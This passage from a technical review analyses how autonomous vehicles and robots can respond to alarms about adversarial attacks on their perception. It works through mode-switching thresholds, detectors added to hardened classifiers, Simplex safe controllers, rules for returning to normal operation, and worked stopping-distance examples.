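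The run is not a fair test of holding the last output on a road, where consecutive frames usually show almost the same scene. A traffic sign's class, for example, stays the same from one frame to the next, but the distance to the car ahead changes. At 97 km/h, a held distance to a stationary car is wrong by 2.7 m after 0.1 seconds and by 27 m after a second. In the emergency-braking example, the attack caused an error of almost 20 m. Holding the last distance for more than about 0.7 seconds would be worse than using the attacked camera's estimate, and both errors are dangerous because they make the car seem farther away than it is.

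A better method keeps both the distance and speed and continues to update the distance, as AdROD's tracker does with the position of a missing object. If the car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle and the last trusted distance was $d_0$, the estimate after $t$ seconds is $d_0 - vt$. Ignoring braking at 6 m/s² makes the estimate wrong by 3 m after one second, much less than 27 m. A system that measures its own speed can correct this error.

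The result that the system holds after an alarm must also come from before the attack. If the detector takes four frames to raise an alarm, the last frame below the threshold may already have been attacked. The system therefore needs to store older results and use one from further back than its usual detection delay.

### When switching pays

When to switch depends on the probability of an attack and on the loss in each mode. Suppose the losses are as follows, in any common unit.

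| Mode | Clean input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 100 |
| Robust | 1 | 20 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the current input is attacked, given its anomaly score. The expected loss is $100p$ in normal mode and $(1-p) + 20p$ in robust mode. Robust mode is better when

$$100p > (1-p) + 20p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{1}{81} \approx 1.2\% .$$

In general, if robust mode adds a loss $C$ on clean inputs and removes a loss $B$ on attacked ones, the system should switch when

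$$p > \frac{C}{B + C} .$$

Even a small probability of attack is enough to justify switching to the robust mode if an attack on the unprotected system would be much worse than an unnecessary switch.

The AgentFormer results show how much the threshold depends on the robust mode. The next table uses average forecast error as the loss.

| Robust mode | Added error on clean paths, $C$ | Error removed under attack, $B$ | Switch when $p$ exceeds |
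|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth the path | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 45% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.66 m | 1.28 m | 34% |
| RobustTraj | 0.05 m | 2.36 m | 2.1% |

Measured by average error, smoothing is worthwhile only if nearly half of the alarms are correct. But average error is a crude measure of harm, because one forecast that puts a car in the wrong lane can matter more than several that get its speed wrong. A designer would want to estimate harm from the vehicle's behavior, such as hard braking and collisions.

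The probability $p$ also depends on how common attacks are. In the earlier example, one frame in a million was attacked, and the detector caught 95% of attacks and flagged 1% of clean frames. Only about one alarm in 10,500 was real, which is far below 1/81, so the system should stay in normal mode even after an alarm. With the same detector, switching at an alarm would be better only if more than about one frame in 7,600 were attacked.

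A system can have more than two modes. Suppose a third mode, light repair, loses 0.2 on clean inputs and 60 on attacked ones. Normal mode is then best when $p$ is below 0.5%, light repair between 0.5% and 2%, and full robust mode above 2%. A single yes-or-no alarm can't choose among three modes, so this design needs a reliable estimate of $p$.

Unfamiliar inputs complicate the rule, because a reconstruction detector also reacts to snow or a strange trailer. Let $p_a$, $p_u$ and $p_c$ be the probabilities of an attacked, unfamiliar and ordinary input, and let $C_u$ be the loss that robust mode adds on unfamiliar ones. Switching pays when

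$$p_a B > p_c\, C + p_u\, C_u .$$

Suppose $B = 80$, $C = 1$ and $C_u = 10$, and an alarm means a 2% chance of an attack and a 40% chance of snow. The left side is 1.6 and the right side is about 4.6, so the system should not switch, even though 2% is above the simple threshold. If robust mode also helped in snow, $C_u$ would be negative and the case for switching would be stronger.

The losses under attack aren't fixed either, because an attacker who knows about both modes can search for the input that does the most harm in whichever mode will be active. The figure of 20 should therefore come from attacks designed against the robust mode. A designer who takes it from attacks on the normal model will switch to the robust mode too readily.

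### A detector with a hardened classifier

A designer can also leave a hardened model on permanently and add a detector to reject attacks that still get through. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, suggest using their detector in this way. It applies reconstruction inside the classifier. Small networks, trained only on clean images, take the features $z_L$ from the last intermediate layer and try to reconstruct the features $z_k$ of earlier layers. The error at layer $k$ is

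$$e_k(x) = \lVert z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $R_k$ is the reconstruction network for that layer.

Yun and colleagues base their detector on the idea that an attack often starts as a small change and grows abruptly at one or two layers, so that earlier and later features no longer fit together. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, they found unusually large growth between layers in about 88% of attacked images, compared with 4% of harmlessly transformed ones. The detector combines two scores. The first reflects the size of the reconstruction errors and how concentrated they are in a few layers, and the second measures how unstable the classifier's output is when the image changes slightly.

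Adding such a detector to a hardened classifier can help, but multiplying their separate failure rates can greatly overstate the benefit. Suppose the classifier labels 50% of attacked images correctly and the detector catches 80% of them. If their failures were independent, an attack would defeat both in $0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$ of cases, and the combination would handle the other 90%. The correct formula is

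$$P(\text{handled}) = 1 - P(\text{fooled})\,P(\text{missed} \mid \text{fooled}) .$$

If every attack that the detector misses also fools the classifier, the combination handles only 80% of attacks, the same as if the classifier were always wrong. If the two never fail on the same attack, the combination handles all of them.

The detector and classifier are likely to fail on some of the same inputs when the detector uses the classifier's own features, because an attack that changes those features in an ordinary-looking way may defeat both. An adaptive attacker will also search for inputs that fool both. A test therefore has to attack the two together and count how often both fail.

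The term "handled" also counts every rejected attack as a success, which is a large assumption. If failures are independent in the example above, the detector rejects 80% of the attacked images, and the classifier would have labelled half of those correctly. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and a rejection a loss of $r$, the expected loss per attack is 50 with the classifier alone and $0.8r + 10$ with the detector added. Adding the detector therefore increases the expected loss when $r$ is greater than 50, even before counting false alarms.

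Rejecting an image may do little harm in a photo-sorting service, because a person can look at it later, but a car keeps moving after it rejects a camera frame. Rejecting the frame keeps one wrong estimate from reaching the planner, but the planner still needs a distance. The rejection is therefore safe only if the car has something else to rely on, such as a recent estimate that is still accurate, a working radar, or a controller that can slow or stop the car without the camera.

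## How planning and control respond, and when normal operation resumes

After an alarm, a vehicle's planner and controller can respond in four main ways. From least to most severe, they can allow for larger prediction errors, slow down and leave more room, hand over to a simpler controller, or stop. All four responses need information about the vehicle and its surroundings, some of which the attack may have corrupted.

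| Response | What it needs | What the attack may have corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for larger errors | A realistic estimate of how wrong the predictions are | The estimate itself, if it comes from the attacked network |
| Slow down and leave more room | The car's own speed, and the distances ahead and behind | Camera distances, but probably not wheel-speed readings |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Position, speed and nearby obstacles | Any sensor that both controllers use |
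| Stop | Working brakes, a clear path and some idea of the traffic behind | The path, if the camera supplies it |

Suppose a planner avoids the region within two standard deviations of another car's predicted position. If an attack shifts the prediction by 3 m and the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the car's true position is well outside that region. Tripling the standard deviation would make the region just large enough to include the car, but an attacked network can output a small standard deviation even when its prediction is wrong, so the planner has no signal to triple it.

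Slowing down is more dependable because it reduces the harm from many kinds of error, and the car can measure its own speed without the camera. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, so stopping suits small robots better. *GONet* (2018) presents a camera-based system, built on a generative model, that can automatically stop an indoor robot before it hits something or falls down stairs. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* suggests that a robot could also avoid an unfamiliar place, or stop and ask a person for help.

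### Falling back on a cautious belief

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a milder fallback for a camera-guided robot. A neural network predicts which actions would lead to a collision, and an autoencoder checks whether the scene resembles the training images. If the reconstruction error is high, the robot uses a cautious prior estimate of collision risk instead of the network's prediction.

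The network is useful because cautious planners make the robot move slowly. According to Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, most practical planners consider only actions within the known part of the map. A network that has learned what corridors usually look like can predict that the way ahead is probably clear, which lets the robot go faster.

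In familiar surroundings, Richter and Roy's robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy, which cuts travel time by a third. If the autoencoder wrongly flagged a fifth of the familiar route and the robot returned to the baseline policy there, it would still save about 27%. False alarms therefore do much less harm with this fallback than with an emergency stop.

Driving 50% faster increases the braking distance 2.25 times. When a robot meets an unfamiliar scene at that speed, it hands control to a cautious policy that would never have got into that situation. If the policy normally drives at the highest speed that lets it stop within the space it sees, it may now be unable to stop in time. The gain in speed doesn't show how often this happens.

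The robot also collects training data while it drives cautiously, so new places gradually become familiar. Richter reports that the system can start with no training at all. Learning this way is convenient for exploring a building but risky under attack, because an altered sign that stays up long enough could enter the training data and stop raising alarms. A designer could reduce this risk by having a person check images recorded during an alarm before the system learns from them.

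### Predicting collisions from familiar-looking copies

A reconstruction error can be large because of a harmless difference, such as a black ceiling where the training images had white ones. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the VAE's reconstructed images, rather than the reconstruction error, to predict collisions for a small robot car.

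1. The VAE makes several different copies of the camera image, all of which resemble the training data.
2. A collision model predicts, for each copy and the planned steering commands, how long the car has before it crashes. The model's weights also vary between samples.
3. The car asks a person to take over if
$$\mu - k\sigma < 2 \text{ seconds},$$
where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted times and $k$ sets how cautious the car is.

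Suppose $k = 2$ and the mean is 5 seconds. Under a black ceiling, the copies may all show a white ceiling but the same walls, so the predictions agree. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the left side is $5 - 2(0.5) = 4$ seconds, and the car drives on. In front of an unfamiliar traffic cone, some copies may show an obstacle and others open floor. If $\sigma = 2$, the left side is $5 - 2(2) = 1$ second, and the car requests help.

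For the main test, McAllister and colleagues trained the models on 53,018 short motions that the car recorded in one building and tested them on 29,138 from another. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drives itself for a given share of the time.

| Rule for asking for help | 50% autonomous | 70% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
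| One collision network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| One network plus VAE likelihood | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| One network on VAE copies | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of networks | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble on VAE copies | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

The likelihood, which is closely related to reconstruction error, did worse than chance. A car that asked for help at random half the time would avert about half the crashes, but this rule averted less than a quarter. An alarm based on unfamiliarity alone would therefore have made this car ask for help mostly at the wrong moments. The rule may have done badly because a plain wall, which is easy to reconstruct, fills the image just before a crash.

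Using the copies helped only a little. At 90% autonomy, the end of the range that matters for a car on a public road, three of the four types of collision model did slightly worse with them. Using an ensemble instead of a single network helped more than adding the VAE.

The results come from recorded drives and optimistically assume that every request for help prevents the crash. The tests included no attacks. An attack that moved the latent code towards an empty corridor could make all the copies agree on the wrong scene, giving a small $\sigma$ and a falsely long time to collision. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may not be robust to unfamiliar inputs.

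A robot can also respond to uncertainty without asking a person for help. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a simulated robot adds up the variance of its collision predictions over the available actions and steers more cautiously when the total is high. It had fewer collisions in unfamiliar situations than a version that ignored the uncertainty.

### Lane centring over a doctored road

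In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) carried uncertainty from perception through to steering to defend openpilot against a patch on the road that looks like dirt to a human driver but can make a car leave its lane within a second.

Openpilot's planner averages the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted path, weighted by the network's confidence in the lane lines. The patch lowers this confidence, so the planner relies more on the predicted path, which comes from the same attacked network and bends out of the lane. Giving one output less weight can therefore make the plan worse if its replacement depends on the same image.

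The defence also uses the drop in confidence as its alarm. After an alarm, a second network processes the image 20 times with randomly chosen units switched off. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty in the model, and the network separately estimates the noise in the data:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 .$$

The planner then moves each lane line inwards by $\sigma_{\text{total}}$. If a lane is 3.6 m wide and the uncertainty is 0.3 m, the usable width is 3.0 m. If the uncertainty reaches 1.8 m further ahead, the two lines meet there. The car steers within this narrowing area and brakes towards a minimum speed.

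Jiao, Liang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of patch position and patch design in a closed-loop simulator at 20 m/s. Without the defence, the car moved 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways, more than the 0.735 m needed to leave a motorway lane. With the defence, it moved 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91%. The reduction averaged about 60% when the patch began 40 m ahead and about 75% when it began 80 or 120 m ahead, possibly because the car had more time to react.

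The system stores its outputs for the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and after an alarm it uses the one with the highest confidence. This part of the design is less convincing than the results. One of the patches was 96 m long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at 20 m/s, so every stored output would soon come from an attacked frame.

The planner also gives more weight to the lane line with less uncertainty, which can pull the path off centre. Suppose the lines are 1.8 m to either side, with an uncertainty of 0.9 m on the left and 0.3 m on the right. The weighted path then lies 0.9 m to the right of centre. Blending this path with openpilot's own and penalising closeness to the lines should reduce the error, but an attacker might exploit the weighting by blurring only one line.

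The alarm does not use reconstruction error, and the tests included no attacker who tried to keep the confidence high. The printed path-planning algorithm reverses the threshold test, so a reimplementation would need to follow the text instead.

### Handing over while recovery is possible

The Simplex architecture, an older idea from control engineering, gives a firmer basis for switching. It has a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) states when this arrangement guarantees safety.

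Let $s$ be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let $f(s,a)$ be the next state after action $a$. If $b(s)$ is the safe controller's action, a recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of states that contains no unsafe ones and satisfies

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, b(s)) \in \mathcal{R}.$$

Once the system is in $\mathcal{R}$, a region of safe states, the safe controller can keep it there forever. The monitor lets the high-performance controller act only if its proposed action leads to a state in $\mathcal{R}$. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over. Either way, the next state is in $\mathcal{R}$, so a system that starts there never reaches an unsafe state.

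The guarantee fails if the handover comes too late. In a simulated artificial pancreas, one of the systems that Phan and colleagues tested, the safe controller can switch off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin that the patient has already received, so it has to take over before an overdose.

The guarantee also requires the monitor to have access to the state and to predict the next one correctly. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, but an attack on perception violates this assumption. They warn that reconstructing the state from partial observations is prone to error.

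### Forty-three metres

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe controller may simply brake as hard as it can. If the car travels at speed $v$, the alarm takes $t$ seconds and the brakes slow the car by $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 10 m during a half-second detection delay and another 33 m while braking at 6 m/s². It therefore needs about 43 m to stop, plus a margin for the brakes to respond.

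| Speed | Distance during a 0.5 s delay | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 8.3 m | 13.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m |

Suppose an attack hides a stationary car 40 m ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s would stop with almost 7 m to spare if there were no delay. Because of the delay, it starts braking at 30 m and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. At 20 m/s, the longest delay that avoids the crash is a third of a second. If the car had slowed to 19 m/s before the attack, it would just stop in time despite the delay, so a small reduction in speed can make up for a slow detector.

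Reconstruction error measures how unusual an image looks, while the car's ability to stop after an alarm depends on speed, distance and grip. With 40 m left to stop, an alarm comes in plenty of time at 10 m/s but too late at 20 m/s. On a wet road where the car can only brake at 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes almost 77 m, and the rain itself may have caused the alarm. If the detector misses the attack, the delay before the car responds has no upper limit.

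An attack that fools the controller can also fool its monitor if the monitor uses the same camera's distance estimate. If the monitor requires a reported distance of at least 43 m, and an attack makes a true distance of 40 m look like 60 m, the monitor will wrongly indicate that the car has room to stop. Designers could raise the requirement to 63 m if they could show that no attack shifts the estimate by more than 20 m, but such a limit is hard to prove. The alternative is to use a distance sensor that the attacker can't interfere with.

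The monitor can then switch to the robust mode if the reconstruction alarm triggers or if the independently measured distance approaches the stopping limit. Here the alarm can only make the switch happen earlier. The guarantee comes from the distance check, so it holds even if the autoencoder misses every attack.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They ran the neural networks and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one computer, so that an attacker who broke into the neural networks' virtual machine could not interfere with the monitor.

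One system balances a pendulum upright. Its monitor combines two angles and two rotation speeds, collected in a vector $x$, into an index $x^{\top}Px$, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1, at the edge of the estimated region from which it can recover.

A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the index one step ahead, because a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. Their guarantee is therefore incomplete, although the pendulum never left the region this way in their experiments.

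The other system is a wheeled rover that drives along corridors. As the rover nears a wall or obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue. The neural-network side has a camera, but the monitor uses only lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly.

When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor commanded a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. In a simulated attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the neural network's requested speeds, to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends and wherever it came too close to the walls, and the rover finished the 20 m course without a safety stop.

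These demonstrations of the distance check are encouraging, but they did not test a reconstruction alarm. Nesti and colleagues leave the use of attack detectors as triggers to future work. The simulated attack changed the network's commands but did not affect the lidar. The speeds were also low. In a 100 ms cycle, the rover travels 0.3 m at its top speed of about 3 m/s, while a vehicle at 20 m/s would travel 2 m.

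The need to avoid false stops also weakened the rover's monitor. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have triggered many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 m wide.

### Returning to normal mode

In the original Simplex design, the safe controller kept control until a person re-enabled the high-performance controller. Phan and colleagues propose two rules for switching back automatically. Under the first, the system simulates the high-performance controller for a set number of steps and returns control to it only if the simulation would not trigger another handover. Under the second, the system waits until the state is well inside the recoverable region.

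A simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s used the distance rule. At that speed, the safe controller takes over if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 m of an obstacle, which is the 0.2 m braking distance plus a safety margin. The neural controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m ensures that the safe controller won't need to take over again for the next four time steps, or 0.4 seconds.

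Similarly, the pendulum's safe controller keeps control until the index falls to 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so by then the pendulum has come back to about a third of the way from balance to the edge.

During an attack, returning to normal operation too early puts the vulnerable model back in control, and the next alarm may come too late. Phan and colleagues say that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, because the monitor can always hand over control again, but this assumes that the monitor has the correct state.

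A reconstruction alarm also needs separate thresholds for entering and leaving robust mode. Suppose the errors in five consecutive frames are 0.061, 0.058, 0.062, 0.057 and 0.063. With a single threshold of 0.060, the system changes mode at every frame. If it enters robust mode above 0.060 but leaves only below 0.045, it changes mode at the first frame and stays in robust mode for the other four.

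Repeated switching can do harm even if both modes work well on their own. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, and suggest separate thresholds or a gradual blend. Blending works for speeds but is dangerous for paths, because if one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average can hit it.

A minimum holding time also helps. It keeps the system in robust mode for a few seconds after the last alarm, so the system doesn't return to normal operation between the affected frames when an attack alters only some of them. But a longer hold also means that each false alarm can keep the car in robust mode for longer. If false alarms came in 36 separate bursts an hour, as in the earlier example, a 10-second hold would keep the car in robust mode about 10% of the time, and a 60-second hold about 45%.

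The detector has to keep scoring the raw input during the hold. If it scored the repaired input, the error would drop at once and the system would return to normal mode during the attack. Even a low score on the raw input may only mean that the attacker has paused, so before returning to normal mode the system should also check that the car has room to stop and that the normal model agrees with an independent sensor.

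Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller while the safe controller is in control. The neural controller keeps proposing actions that are not carried out, and it learns from those that would have caused a handover. In a test from 1,000 starting points, retraining reduced the number of runs that would have needed a handover from 100 to 8. This is impressive when the controller itself was at fault, but if an attack corrupted the observations, retraining could teach the controller the wrong behavior.

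### Braking for nothing

A false alarm that triggers hard braking can cause a crash. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s with a 20 m gap, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If a false alarm makes the car in front brake at 6 m/s², it stops after 33 m. The car behind needs 63 m to stop, 30 m before its driver reacts and 33 m after, but it has only 53 m, so it hits the car in front.

If the car in front slows at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind can brake in time, and the gap shrinks by only about 3 m. This is a good reason to brake gently when an alarm is uncertain and to brake hard only when another sensor confirms the danger.

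An attacker can also raise alarms on purpose, and a holding time makes this attack easier. At ten frames per second, a 30-second hold lasts 300 frames. If three suspicious frames in a row raise the alarm, altering 1% of the frames is enough to keep the car in robust mode permanently. A rule that only a person can restore normal mode is even easier to exploit, because a single alarm disables the system until someone arrives.

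Provoking an alarm can be a serious new threat if a printed pattern affects every car that passes, or if someone can trigger alarms remotely in many cars at once. Otherwise it may not be, because anyone can already stop an automated car by throwing a box in front of it. The best protection is probably a robust mode in which the car can drive safely for a long time, so that an attack does little more than delay it.

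### Errors that would change the plan

The detector would avoid many unnecessary alarms if it ignored errors that don't affect driving. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) criticises Richter and Roy's autoencoder for not doing this. The autoencoder worked well for a model car in a hallway, but real streets contain many irrelevant details, such as the shapes of clouds and the colours of shop signs. The paper instead proposes checking only the features that matter to the trained driving network. *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Chen, Yoon and Shao, also ties the detector to what the prediction network has learned.

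This should reduce false alarms, but an attack can also change which features the network relies on. A detector that takes its list of important features from an attacked network may then check the wrong part of the image.

The idea can go one step further and compare plans instead of features. Let $u(y)$ be the plan that the planner makes from a perception result $y$, and let $J(u, y)$ be the cost of plan $u$ if $y$ is true. If $\hat y$ is the normal model's result and $\tilde y$ an alternative from another sensor or model, the system can raise an alarm when

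$$J(u(\hat y), \tilde y) - J(u(\tilde y), \tilde y)$$

exceeds a threshold. This is the extra cost of acting on the normal result if the alternative is right.

Suppose the camera reports a stationary car 80 m ahead and the lidar reports it at 60 m. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs only about 13 m to stop, so both distances lead to the same plan, the extra cost is zero, and no alarm sounds. Now suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, the camera reports 60 m, and the lidar reports 40 m. The disagreement is still 20 m, but the vehicle would drive on if it used the camera's distance and brake immediately if it used the lidar's, so the alarm sounds.

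The comparison depends on how reliable the alternative $\tilde y$ is. If $\tilde y$ comes from the VAE's copy of the same image, an attack that survives in the copy will distort both plans. The cost function also has to include all the consequences that matter. For example, a three-second planning horizon excludes the effects of an error that becomes dangerous after five seconds.

An alarm raised only when the plan would change also gives less warning. The camera on a car travelling at 20 m/s may show a strange patch on the road 40 m ahead, two seconds before the car reaches it, when the patch does not yet affect the plan. The car could respond to a reconstruction alarm by slowing gently during that time, even if most such alarms turn out to be false. Slowing at 2 m/s² for two seconds would reduce its speed to 16 m/s and its stopping distance, including the half-second delay, from 43 m to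 29 m. The car could then brake hard only if there is evidence that the error affects the plan.
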